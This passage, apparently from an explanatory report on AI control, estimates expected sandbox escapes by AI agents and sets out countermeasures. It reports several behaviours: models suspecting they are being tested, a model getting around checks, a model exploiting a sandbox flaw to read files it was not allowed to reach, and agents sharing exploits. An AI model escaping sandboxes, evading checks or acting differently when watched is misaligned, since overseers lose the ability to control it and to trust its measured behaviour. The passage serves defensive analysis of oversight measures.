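If a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks of this kind in a stronger sandbox, and an agent has a 5% chance of finding a way out on each task, then at the measured rates for f the company could expect about 195 escapes with Mythos 5 and 16 with Mythos 5.2. The real improvement may be smaller, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

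Ordinary work gives a model fewer reasons to escape. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 getting around checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always to finish a user's task. That rate could still mean almost 100 cases in a million completions. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach.

The calculation of 16 escapes is misleading if agents can share what they find, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the sandbox has a flaw that all the agents learn to use. The average is still about 16, but there are no escapes 95% of the time and about 310 the other 5%. A company that has seen no escapes for months may therefore have learned little about how bad the first failure will be. It needs to be able to stop all its agents as soon as one gets out.

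The company can verify its claims better here than in any of the other situations. It controls the weights and the surroundings, can record everything the agents do, and can have other agents attack the barriers before each new model starts work. It can also plant harmless opportunities to break the rules among real tasks, to measure the agents' restraint when they are less likely to realise they are being tested.
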